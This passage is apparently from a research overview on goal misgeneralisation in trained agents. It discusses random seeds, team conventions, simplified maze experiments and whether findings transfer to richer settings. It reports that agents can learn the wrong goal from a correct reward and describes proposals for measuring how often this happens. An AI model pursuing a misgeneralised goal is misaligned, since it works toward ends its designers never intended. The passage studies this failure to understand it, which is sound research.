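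The random seed can affect each agent's policy and the conventions a team develops, so a conclusion about a training method requires testing several separately trained teams, not just one team many times. A conclusion about one trained team still requires many tests of that team.

### Do results from small games apply elsewhere?

Small games let researchers repeat training hundreds of times. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes, but the simplification may have changed the result. The researchers suggest that their maze may not be varied enough for agents to learn anything general about shape, and that real-world images rarely contain colours that appear in only one of the three grids. They still expect agents in more complex visual environments to show preferences between colour and shape.

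The experiments establish that agents can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, since one clear case is enough to show this. They don't establish how often it happens, partly because researchers designed many of them to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues suggest testing agents on variations of features that stayed fixed in training, and measuring what fraction of those features lead to goal misgeneralisation.

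Particular cues and numbers are less likely to carry over to another setup. An agent that receives a list of objects can't pick up a cue found only in a colour grid, and an agent that plays with many partners may not learn the habits of any one of them. Results from a single learner can suggest what to test in a team, but researchers need to test the team itself, and test it again if they retrain it.
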